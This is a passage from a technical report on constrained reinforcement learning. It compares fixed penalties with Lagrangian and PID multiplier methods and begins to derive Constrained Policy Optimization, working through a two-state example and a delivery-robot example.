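Between those extremes, the two formulations still trace the same trade-off curve. When J_r is plotted against J_c, the policies in the example lie on a straight line from (0, 0.5) to (0.75, 2.0). A budget can select any point on this line, but with a fixed penalty weight λ, either one end is optimal or every point is. In a larger problem, the best achievable reward rises with the budget along several straight segments, each less steep than the last. Sweeping λ finds the corners where these segments meet,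 and mixing the policies at two adjacent corners gives every point between them.

A designer who has tried a range of penalty weights can therefore still reach the constrained optimum, in this example by using the mixture of always-move and always-stay runs described earlier. Szepesvári is unsure which users would be happy with such randomised solutions.

### A budget has units, a price needs an exchange rate

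Even when some penalty weight gives an acceptable policy, the designer has to find that weight. A budget limits only the cost, for example to one rescue a week or a mean delay of 50 milliseconds. The right penalty weight also depends on how much reward the agent can obtain by incurring the cost, which the designer often learns only by training the agent.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent gets better at its work in R, so its reward there rises from 1 to 2 per step. A move is now worth 1 + 2 = 3, so the threshold value of λ above which the agent stops moving rises from 2 to 3. If the designer had chosen λ = 2.5 to stop the agent from moving, it now always moves and incurs a cost of 0.75. The solution to the constrained problem is still to move with probability 0.2, at a cost of 0.25. Changing the discount factor also changes the threshold. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, it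 is 10. For the delivery robot in the first example, it is about 2.52 deliveries per rescue.

With several costs, the designer has to tune all the penalty weights together. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a navigation task. The agent has to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. These percentages are easy to state, but a penalised reward needs three weights, and none of them follows from a percentage. The agent ignores the requirements if the weights are too low and is distracted from reaching the goal if they are too high. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a robotics paper, finds no systematic procedure for tuning the weights in a reward made of many terms, and proposes constraints to reduce the trial and error.

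Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, measured that trial and error in supervised learning. They wanted a neural network classifier with at least half of its weights set to zero. They had to train the network five times to find a satisfactory penalty by bisecting between one that left too many weights and one that left too few. A method that adjusts the penalty during training can reach the target in one run. The adjustment added 1.6% to the training time in this setting and 5.2% in a classification task, far less than the repeated runs added.

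They argue more broadly that a poorly chosen penalty can change which problem is being solved, whereas a poor learning rate usually means solving the right problem badly. In the two-state example, an algorithm that solves the penalised problem perfectly at λ = 1.99 returns a policy that uses three times the budget.

### Whether one reward can express every goal

The failure of fixed penalties to replace constraints bears on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If that is right, a constrained problem is only an awkward way to write an unconstrained one.

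Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended a related view in 2021, arguing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They preferred general methods based on scalar reward to separate treatments of multi-objective or risk-sensitive problems. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply that quotes both points, disputes that preference. The two-state example supports the reply on one point, because meeting a budget is a different aim from maximising a weighted combination of objectives.

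Formal work has since made the disagreement more precise. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) defines three kinds of task and proves that each kind includes tasks that, in some environments, no reward based on the current state and action can capture. It also gives efficient algorithms that construct such a reward for a given task or determine that none exists. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) build on the axioms of expected utility theory to set out the conditions that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, but they neither confirm nor refute it.

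Preferences under a budget violate those axioms. Expected utility theory requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers A to any lottery between A and B. With a budget of 1/4, always staying is better than always moving, because always moving is infeasible. But a lottery that selects the always-moving policy a third of the time, and the always-staying policy otherwise, is feasible and earns 1.0, so it is better than always staying. Assigning a single number to each outcome and averaging over the lottery cannot produce that ranking.

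*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more general account of what the reward hypothesis leaves out. A scalar reward cannot represent goals that are incomparable, where neither outcome is better than the other, or incommensurable, where no amount of one good makes up for a loss of another. The paper concludes that designers should know what they are assuming and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not that they should give up scalar rewards.

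One good reply on behalf of the hypothesis is that few people hold the preferences that a hard limit implies. An operator who sets the limit at 0.25 rarely thinks that 0.251 is unacceptable and 0.249 is fine. Ramirez and colleagues grant that when the aim is to discourage something rather than to enforce a requirement, a hard limit may draw a sharper boundary than the problem warrants, and a penalty is the more natural model.

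The other reply is that the impossibility applies only to a fixed set of states and actions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid it by adding the multiplier to the state, so the policy can choose different actions in the same situation depending on the multiplier's value. Szepesvári finds the hypothesis limiting for anyone who starts from a constrained problem. He still recommends giving priority to single-objective methods, because a constrained algorithm can use them to improve the policy while it readjusts the weights.

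### When a large enough penalty does enforce a limit

If a robot must never fall off a shelf, the budget for falls is zero, so no falls can be traded for reward. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under certain conditions, a finite penalty is enough to enforce such a limit.

A state is viable if some controller can avoid failure from it forever. From any other state, failure is certain, and the theorem assumes that it occurs within a fixed number of steps T. A penalty p for failing then lowers the value of every non-viable state by at least γᵀp. The agent can collect only limited reward before failing, so a large enough p makes leaving the viable states worse than remaining in them, whatever the agent does next. An optimal controller therefore never leaves them and never incurs the penalty, so its return equals that of the best safe controller. In theory,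 raising the penalty further does no harm.

Randomising is unnecessary here because a budget of zero only rules out certain actions. The agent faces an ordinary MDP restricted to the viable states, which has a deterministic optimum. For the same reason, any penalty weight above 2 gives the correct policy in the two-state example with a budget of zero.

The required penalty can still be large, especially if failure takes a long time. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot moves along a shelf and can gain reward by falling off one edge. By their formula, with the settings they plot, the penalty must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time and about 295 if it takes 5. The minimum grows exponentially with the time to failure because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. They advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable, if the designer can identify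 it.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on the reward for the task. For a simulated satellite that has to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range, any positive penalty is enough if the only reward is for being at the target orbit. If every position near the target is rewarded, whatever the speed, the satellite earns reward in states from which it is already bound to fail. The penalty then had to be 111, against a reward of 1 per step.

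None of this carries over to budgets above zero. Massiani and colleagues give a two-action example with a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk. The best policy within that limit takes the unsafe action with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of 10 makes this policy optimal, but it makes every other probability of taking the unsafe action optimal too. Their theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics, though they expect it to extend to noisy systems in which some controller can still rule out failure. If noise makes some risk unavoidable, they recommend a bounded-risk constraint and expect that penalising failure would produce worse controllers.

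A non-zero budget does have an exact penalty of another kind, which charges only for the excess:

maximise J_r − λ max(0, J_c − d).

In the two-state example, the penalised total rises by 2 for each unit of cost up to 1/4. Beyond that it changes by 2 − λ per unit, so for every λ above 2 the only optimum has a cost of exactly 1/4. Classical penalty methods penalise violations in this way, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt them from their criticism. In reinforcement learning, however, the excess depends on the policy's expected total cost over all runs, which no single-step reward r(s, a) can express. An ordinary algorithm therefore cannot maximise the penalised total without modification.

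### Fixed penalties and neural networks

In a finite CMDP with a feasible policy, there is always a penalty coefficient for which the constrained optimum also maximises the penalised reward, though other policies may tie with it. This is because reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. Neither is linear in the weights of a neural network, and without linearity the constrained optimum may not maximise the penalised reward for any coefficient.

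Ramirez and colleagues show this with a one-variable problem: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. With a penalty, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. For c below 1, the solution is x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and violates the constraint for every ε. For c above 1, it is x = 0, which satisfies the constraint with unnecessary slack and puts cos x at its maximum. At c = 1, both endpoints minimise the penalised objective, and the correct answer between them gives a higher value. No value of c recovers the correct answer, including the true multiplier of the constrained problem. In their experiments, an augmented Lagrangian method, which combines an adjustable multiplier with a penalty on violations, found the correct answer for all eight limits they tried.

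They conclude that when a requirement is not negotiable, a designer should start from the constrained problem and choose a method to solve it. With a fixed penalty, training may trade the requirement away for better performance, and the designer has to check afterwards whether the network meets it.

The paper also discusses objections to this position. A penalty fits into standard training code and often gives an adequate result after moderate tuning. Constrained training can be more delicate, and it adds its own settings. A network may also satisfy a requirement on its training data but violate it on new data, and this failure can stay hidden until deployment. The paper treats most of these objections as reasons to improve constrained methods, and points out that a penalty does not make compliance carry over to new data either.

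Their experiments support the claim about tuning more strongly than any claim that penalties fail in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed constrained algorithms such as CPO and found useful controllers that met the constraints on a suite of simulated safety tasks. This is consistent with theory, because a well-tuned penalty may lead to a policy just inside the budget, and a constrained algorithm may fail to reach its intended optimum. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network represents the controller, even for a budget of zero.

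## Learning the multiplier: Lagrangian methods from RCPO to PID control

A designer seldom knows the right penalty weight in advance, so Lagrangian methods learn it during training. They raise the weight while the agent's cost is over the budget, lower it while the cost is under, and improve the policy between these updates with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. These methods are simple and widely used, but the cost tends to swing above and below the budget during training. Much of the work on them since 2018 has been aimed at damping those swings.

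### The Lagrangian and its dual

For a problem with one cost, the *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

This is the penalised total J_r − λJ_c plus λd. The extra term does not depend on the policy, so for a fixed λ the same policies are best as before. It matters when λ changes. A feasible policy has J_c − d at or below zero, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The *dual function*

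g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

is therefore an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy, whatever λ is. The dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound, and the *duality gap* is the difference between that bound and the best feasible reward.

In the two-state example, with m for the expected discounted number of moves and a budget of 1/4, the Lagrangian is 0.5 + λ/4 + (2 − λ)m. When λ is below 2, always moving (m = 0.75) is best and g(λ) = 2 − λ/2; when λ is above 2, always staying is best and g(λ) = 0.5 + λ/4. The minimum of g is therefore 1.0, at λ = 2. The best policy within the budget also earns 1.0, so the gap is zero.

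The dual function is always convex, because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ. Its slope at λ is −(J_c − d), evaluated at the policy that maximises the Lagrangian. Gradient descent on g therefore alternates between two updates:

1. Find a policy that maximises J_r − λJ_c.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

An algorithm of this kind is a *primal-dual method*. With a neural network, the first update is usually only a few policy gradient steps.

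### When the duality gap is zero

In a finite problem with a feasible policy, the duality gap is zero by the duality theorem for linear programs. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved the same for continuous states and actions in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). They assume bounded rewards and costs and *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint by a positive margin.

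J_r and J_c are not linear in the policy, so the proof of their result instead considers the best achievable reward as a function of the budget. The gap is zero if this function is concave. To show that it is, the proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so the average belongs to some policy, and that policy's reward and cost are the averages of the original two. The best reward for the average budget is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards, so the function is concave. In the example, the best reward is 0.5 + 2d for budgets d up to 0.75 and stays at 2.0 beyond that. Its slope at the chosen budget is 2, which is the optimal multiplier.

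Slater's condition also limits how large the multiplier can be. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use the bound

λ* ≤ (best feasible reward − reward of the policy with slack) / slack.

The policy of always staying earns 0.5 and leaves the whole budget of 0.25 unused, so the bound is (1.0 − 0.5)/0.25 = 2, which is exact here. With a budget of zero, no policy has any slack, and every λ of 2 or more is optimal.

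The proof relies on each policy having a single occupancy measure, which no longer holds when the transition probabilities are uncertain. A *robust* CMDP allows for a range of transition probabilities and evaluates the reward and the cost separately, each under the probabilities that are worst for it. Suppose the success rate of attempts to move out of L is unknown. Every attempt earns a reward of 1, but only a successful one incurs a cost of 1. If the agent attempts to move with probability p, its lowest reward is 0.5 + 1.5p, when every attempt fails, and its highest cost is 1.5p/(1 + p), when every attempt succeeds. The largest p within a budget of 1/4 is 0.2, which guarantees a reward of 0.8, but the lowest dual bound is 1.0.

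Randomising once at the start closes this gap of 0.2. Suppose the agent always attempts to move in a third of its runs and never does in the rest. Its worst-case cost is then 0.25 and its worst-case reward is 1.0. Some stationary policy has the same reward and cost as this mixture if the transitions are known, but when they are uncertain, no single stationary policy matches it under all of them.

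Paternain and colleagues prove an approximate result for neural networks. If the network can represent every policy to within an error ε in every state, restricting the search to the network's policies lowers the optimal dual value by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε times the constant. They acknowledge that most networks in use do not meet the condition for small ε, because these networks output only the mean of an action distribution and sometimes its variance.

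The bound is also on the dual value, and the network may be unable to represent a policy that achieves that value within the budget. If a network can represent only deterministic policies, its dual function in the two-state example is the same as before, with a minimum of 1.0, because for each λ some deterministic policy is optimal. But the only deterministic policy within the budget earns 0.5.

Paternain and colleagues tested the theory in a small grid world where the shortest route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they solved the policy update exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and levelled off near zero. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, left larger gaps, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned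 the task.

### The updates in the two-state example

A zero gap identifies the right multiplier, but more than one policy may be optimal at that multiplier. The table shows the two updates with an exact best response and η = 0.5, starting from λ = 0. When policies tie, the agent always moves.

| Iteration | λ | What the agent does in L | J_r | J_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0 to 1.75 | Always moves | 2.0 | 0.75 |
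| 8 | 2.00 | Always moves (tie) | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 2.25 | Always stays | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.125 | Always stays | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 2.00 | Always moves (tie) | 2.0 | 0.75 |

The policy that always moves exceeds the budget by 0.5, so λ rises by 0.25 per update until it reaches 2, and from then on it repeats the same three values. Every policy the algorithm produces either uses three times the budget or earns half the achievable reward, even though the dual function stays within 0.0625 of its minimum once the cycle starts.

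However, the average over a cycle is optimal. The agent moves in one iteration out of three, which gives an average cost of 0.25 and an average reward of 1.0. The early iterations also affect the running average less and less. As long as λ never hits zero, it equals η times the total by which the costs so far have exceeded the budget. When λ is back at 2, that total is 2/0.5 = 4, so after 308 iterations the average cost is 0.25 + 4/308, or about 0.263.

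Using the average means storing the policies and drawing one at random for each run. Averaging the probability of moving does not work, because moving with probability 1/3 at every step exceeds the budget. Moskovitz and colleagues add that averaging the weights of a deep network is also ineffective. The guarantee for the average does not extend to the final network on its own.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

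*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) combined the multiplier update with actor-critic learning, in which one network chooses actions and another, the *critic*, estimates how good each state is. The RCPO algorithm works on three timescales, with the largest step size for the critic, a smaller one for the policy and the smallest for λ. The step sizes shrink during training, and λ's shrinks faster than the policy's. A proof can then treat the policy and λ as constant while the critic converges, and λ as constant while the policy converges.

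RCPO's critic learns the value of the penalised reward r − λc, so the method needs few changes to standard code. The discounted penalty only guides the policy towards meeting the original constraint. The update to λ uses that constraint directly, measured over whole episodes, so the constraint need not be on a discounted total. It can limit the average torque of a robot's motors, for example, or the probability of a crash.

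Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy, though they do not claim an optimal one, if every local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the original constraint. This assumption is plausible for a torque limit, since a motionless robot uses no torque. If the assumption fails, training can settle on an infeasible policy.

Smaller multiplier steps keep λ closer to 2 in the two-state example, but the policy still flips, and each swing lasts longer. They also delay the penalty at the start, when the agent is furthest over budget. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm, is designed to avoid this early constraint violation by keeping every policy update close to feasible.

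The first experiment used a grid world in which a Mars rover sometimes slips in a random direction. Shorter routes to the goal pass more rocks, and hitting a rock ends the episode. RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method without the penalised critic, whether the crash probability was limited to 1% or 50%.

The second experiment limited average torque to 25% in six simulated robots, each trained for a million steps. The table compares RCPO with unpenalised training and with one of the fixed penalties that Tessler and colleagues tried. Each cell gives the average torque, then the reward.

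| Robot | No penalty | Fixed λ = 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same fixed penalty left two robots over the limit and stopped HalfCheetah from earning any reward, which supports adapting λ to each task. RCPO ended slightly over the limit in three of the six tasks and stayed well under it on Ant. Its worst result was on Walker2d, where training with no penalty already met the limit and earned almost six times as much reward.

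### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian adds a learned multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience and uses it for several policy updates. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio ρ = π_θ(a | s)/π_old(a | s), which measures how much the action's probability has changed under the new policy. It then clips this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.1 or 0.2.

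Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use a clipped objective for the cost as well as for the reward. Written out with their scaling, the loss to minimise is

loss(θ) = −[ E min(ρA_r, clip(ρ)A_r) − λ E max(ρA_c, clip(ρ)A_c) ] / (1 + λ).

The minimum in the first term removes the incentive to raise a rewarding action's probability by more than the clip allows. The second term uses a maximum because the goal is to lower the cost. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights sum to 1, so a large λ cannot make the update too large. At λ = 2, the reward has a weight of 1/3 and the cost has a weight of 2/3.

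After each batch, the algorithm estimates the average episode cost and adjusts λ once. It uses separate critics to compute the reward and cost advantages. If λ jumps from 2 to 4, the new weights apply to both sets of advantages immediately. RCPO's single critic would still be estimating the value of r − 2c and would have to learn the value of r − 4c, so Stooke and colleagues prefer separate critics when λ may change quickly.

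Other reinforcement learning algorithms need only a similar change. *SGPC* (2026) gives the version for off-policy methods, which reuse data collected by earlier policies. The policy minimises −Q_r + λQ_c, where separate networks estimate the reward action value Q_r and the cost action value Q_c. Using this objective in the standard algorithms SAC and TD3 gives SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag.

The step size for λ still depends on the units of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the optimal policy is the same but the optimal λ is ten times larger, and λ takes longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues therefore multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. In a navigation task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, this made the learning curves nearly identical.

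### Oscillation and PID control

Stooke and colleagues explain the swings in cost by treating λ as the output of a controller. The standard update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. While the cost is above the budget, λ rises, so it peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the budget. By then λ is too high and pushes the cost well below the budget. λ then falls until the cost returns to the budget, by which time it is too low to keep the cost from exceeding the budget again. In one of their runs with a simulated four-legged robot, λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

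A version of the two-state example with small updates shows why the swings persist. Suppose m changes at the rate 2 − λ, which is the slope of the Lagrangian, and λ changes at the rate K_I(m − d). Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

m″ + K_I(m − d) = 0,

the equation of a spring without friction. The number of moves swings around the budget forever. In other problems, the curvature of the reward and cost can provide some friction, but here both are linear in m.

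The remedy of Stooke and colleagues is PID control, which engineers use in all sorts of machinery. It adds a *proportional* and a *derivative* term to the integral one. After each batch, with Δ = J_c − d for the current violation, the algorithm computes

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − previous J_c)).

The proportional term responds to the current violation, so λ starts to fall as soon as the cost does. In the spring equation it adds K_P m′, which acts as friction and makes the swings die out. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising and can raise λ before the cost reaches the budget. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it does not slow improvement. The integral term is still necessary because the other two terms are zero when the cost holds steady at the budget. Without the integral, λ would then drop to zero and the agent would go over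 budget again.

Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method, so the two are easy to compare. Stooke and colleagues tested both on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and saw swings or slow-settling overshoot with the ordinary method in most of the environments. In one of the harder tasks, with a cost limit of 50, raising K_I far enough removed the swings even with K_P and K_D at zero, but the reward fell. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most swings shrank to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and the reward stayed high for K_I below 0.1, so K_I does not need close tuning within a range of about a factor of 1,000. In another task, with a cost limit of 200, they found that a K_I of 0.1 without the proportional term made λ jump between extremes from one update to the next, which likely explains the lost reward.

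Stooke and colleagues repeated the test in three more tasks, averaging four runs per setting. The proportional term reduced total violations in all three when K_I was below 0.1. In a separate test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. These are good results for such a small change to the algorithm, although they tuned the controller by hand and left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to later work.

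Later comparisons have been less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different method for limits that must hold on every run, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In a driving task, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the 99th-percentile episode cost was 83 with it and 64 without. On another task, none of the Lagrangian methods converged. In a small experiment by Ding and colleagues, PID control removed the oscillation but settled on a policy that earned far less reward than the optimal one.

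Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID updates still oscillate because they are sensitive to their settings and respond late. They replace PID control with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Their method includes the ordinary and PID Lagrangian methods as special cases. They report up to 74% fewer violations and 67% lower average costs. These are the developers' own best-case figures, and a lower average cost is an advantage only if the method maintains reward.

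### Making the final policy converge

Convergence can be *average-iterate*, where the average of all policies so far approaches the optimum, or *last-iterate*, where the current policy does. Moskovitz and colleagues show how easy it is to mistake the first for the second. They trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, so the policy at the end of training was often one of these two extremes.

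The ReLOAD algorithm uses *optimistic* gradients. Each update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to a guess at the next gradient. In the simplest game of this type, one player picks x to minimise the product xy and the other picks y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0. Ordinary gradient steps always move at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the players spiral outwards. The optimistic correction bends the path inwards so that it converges to zero.

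Moskovitz and colleagues prove that applying the correction only to λ, and leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged, is not enough in general. In the xy game, one optimistic player and one ordinary player circle the solution without reaching it. PID control also changes only the λ update, but it can still work in practice because it uses a different correction and a real problem may itself damp the oscillations. Even so, improving the multiplier update alone gives no general guarantee for the last policy.

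Ding and colleagues analyse two methods that update the policy and the multiplier simultaneously with the same step size. The first is regularised by a bonus for randomness in the policy's objective and a penalty on large multipliers, both with a small weight τ. With the bonus, each λ has a single best policy that changes smoothly with λ, which removes the tie at λ = 2 in the two-state example.

The solution to the regularised problem is slightly different and exceeds the budget by τλ. With τ = 0.01, the agent in the example would have a cost of about 0.27. A designer can correct for this by training with a slightly tighter budget, and Ding and colleagues prove that with a suitable margin the last policy is feasible and nearly optimal. However, under their guarantee, the number of iterations needed to come within ε of the optimum grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64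 times as many.

Their second method uses optimistic gradients for both the policy and the multiplier. Its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration, which is much faster. The theorem assumes that the agent can start in any state with positive probability and that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies. The two-state example satisfies both assumptions, but many tasks with a fixed starting position violate the first. The factor also depends on the problem and can be very close to 1. Ding and colleagues extend the slower, regularised method to function approximation, with an extra error for what the approximation cannot represent. They prove the faster rate only for policies with a separate entry for every state and action.

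Another option is to keep updating the multiplier after training. In the approach of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, λ is an input to the policy, so training has to produce good behaviour for a range of multipliers instead of a single compromise policy. For the two-state agent, such a policy would always move when λ is below 2 and always stay when it is above. If the operator updates λ after each batch of runs, the agent goes through the same cycle as in the table, and a third of the batches use the policy that moves. The system then meets its budget by switching between the two policies. This suits an operator who cares about the long-run average and can measure costs during use, but not one who needs each batch of runs to stay within the budget.

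### How much the update rule matters

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested Lagrangian methods on eight standard simulated tasks, four in navigation and four with a speed limit. They first trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, to map the trade-off between reward and cost. Then, for each of two cost limits per task, they compared the best fixed value with the ordinary gradient update and with a PID update. The study took 2,480 training runs.

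The best λ differed widely between tasks and between limits within a task, and results at the same λ varied considerably between training runs. In one navigation task, tightening the limit below about 20 reduced reward a lot, while loosening it beyond 20 increased reward only a little. In another, reward rose almost steadily with the limit. An algorithm's ranking at one arbitrary limit may therefore not hold at another, so Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several.

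Neither update rule was consistently better. With a limit of 25 in the first of those navigation tasks, the PID update had a reward of 46.1 and a cost of 23.4, compared with 41.8 and 19.9 for the gradient update. In a task where the robot must reach a goal, with a limit of 10, the gradient update kept the cost to 9.1, but its reward was only 6.6. The PID update had a reward of 22.3, but its cost was 27.5, almost three times the limit. Over all 16 combinations of task and limit, the average cost exceeded the limit four times with the gradient update and seven times each with the PID update and the best fixed λ.

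This is weak evidence against PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. The gradient update had a step size of 0.035, 350 times the PID update's integral gain, and Stooke and colleagues had obtained their results with a K_P of 0.25 or 1. The two studies scaled costs differently, so their gains are not directly comparable, but a controller with such small gains probably responds too slowly to show what the method can do.

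Even when Spoor and colleagues retrained with a fixed multiplier chosen from a sweep of 25 values for the same task and limit, the cost exceeded the limit in almost half of the cases. Some individual training runs also broke the limit when the average across runs was within it. For the speed-limited HalfCheetah robot with a limit of 25, the PID update's average cost was 16.8, with a standard deviation of 28.3 across the ten runs. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the operator needs, which would make a violation in the final policy less likely but give up some reward.

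## Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO)

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) predicts the costs of nearby policies before the agent runs them, and picks the best one whose predicted cost is within the budget. A Lagrangian method, by contrast, raises its multiplier only after the agent has run a policy that exceeds the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) introduced CPO as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for constrained problems that guarantees near-satisfaction of the constraint at every iteration. The guarantee is a proven upper bound on the violation, but at ordinary settings the bound is larger than any violation the agent could commit. CPO stayed close to its budget in the original experiments, probably because its predictions are accurate when updates are small.

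### Predicting the cost of a new policy

Suppose the agent has run a policy π and knows its cost advantages A_c. The cost of any other policy π′ then satisfies

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = Σ ν′(s) π′(a | s) A_c(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and ν′(s) is the expected discounted number of visits that π′ makes to s. The same *performance-difference identity* holds for reward.

The proof uses the same cancellation that lets potential-based shaping leave the optimal policies unchanged. The advantage A_c(s, a) is the expected value of c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s), where V_c is the cost value under the old policy π. Summing these terms with discounting along a run of the new policy π′ cancels every intermediate V_c and leaves the run's total discounted cost minus V_c(s₀). On average over runs, this equals J_c(π′) − J_c(π).

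In the delivery robot example, the old policy is the cautious one, which always recharges on a low battery. Its cost is therefore zero, and delivering on a low battery has a cost advantage of 0.2. The bold policy, which never recharges, makes 6.16 discounted visits to the low-battery state and delivers each time. Its cost is 6.16 × 0.2 = 1.23, as in the first table of this report.

The agent cannot use the identity directly, because it needs the figure of 6.16. Without a model, the only way to learn how often the bold policy reaches each state is to run it, and the point of the prediction is to know the cost before doing so. CPO therefore uses the visits ν(s) that the old policy made:

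predicted J_c(π′) = J_c(π) + Σ ν(s) π′(a | s) A_c(s, a).

Achiam and colleagues call such a substitute a *surrogate*. The surrogate uses the cautious robot's 3.10 discounted visits to the low state, so it estimates the bold policy's cost at 0.62, half the true cost. It leaves out the extra time that a robot spends on a low battery when it does not recharge. With a budget of 0.5, a designer who relied on the surrogate would let the robot deliver with probability 0.81, for a true cost of 0.83.

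Smaller changes give much better predictions. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost is never higher than

predicted J_c(π′) + 2γεT/(1 − γ)².

T measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old policy's. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in each state, averaged over the states the old policy visits. The quantity ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage.

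The surrogate assigns at most 2γT/(1 − γ)² visits to the wrong states, and each of these visits changes the cost by at most ε. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the new policy can choose a different action at any step, and the other because a different action can alter every later state. A corresponding lower bound holds for the reward.

| Chance that the robot delivers on a low battery | Predicted J_c | True J_c | Upper bound on J_c |
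|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.059 |
| 0.2 | 0.124 | 0.138 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 11.8 |

In the first row the prediction is 2.5% too low, and the bound is within a factor of two of the true cost. In the last row the bound is almost ten times the true cost.

### The trust region

An algorithm that relies on the surrogate has to keep each new policy close to the current one. CPO does this with the method from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm for unconstrained problems introduced in a 2015 paper of the same name.

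An ordinary policy gradient step limits how far the parameters θ move. OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a page of teaching material, warns that even seemingly small differences in the parameters can make very large differences to performance, so a single bad step can ruin a policy. TRPO limits the change in the action probabilities instead. It measures the change in each state by the KL divergence,

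Σₐ π′(a | s) log( π′(a | s) / π(a | s) ),

and requires the average over visited states to be at most δ. The policies that meet this limit form the *trust region*. With δ = 0.01, a policy that chooses evenly between two actions in every state can shift to about 57% and 43%. The divergence is infinite if the new policy takes an action that the old one never takes, so a trust-region method has to start with a policy that gives every action some probability. The cautious robot, which never delivers on a low battery, could not begin to.

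The theory behind TRPO supports penalizing the divergence rather than limiting it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that TRPO uses a limit because no single penalty coefficient works well across different problems, or even throughout one training run. Designers of constrained problems prefer limits to penalties for much the same reason.

CPO adds the predicted cost to TRPO's problem. With π_k for the current policy and ν_k for its visits, the next policy is the solution of

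maximise Σ ν_k(s) π(a | s) A_r(s, a)

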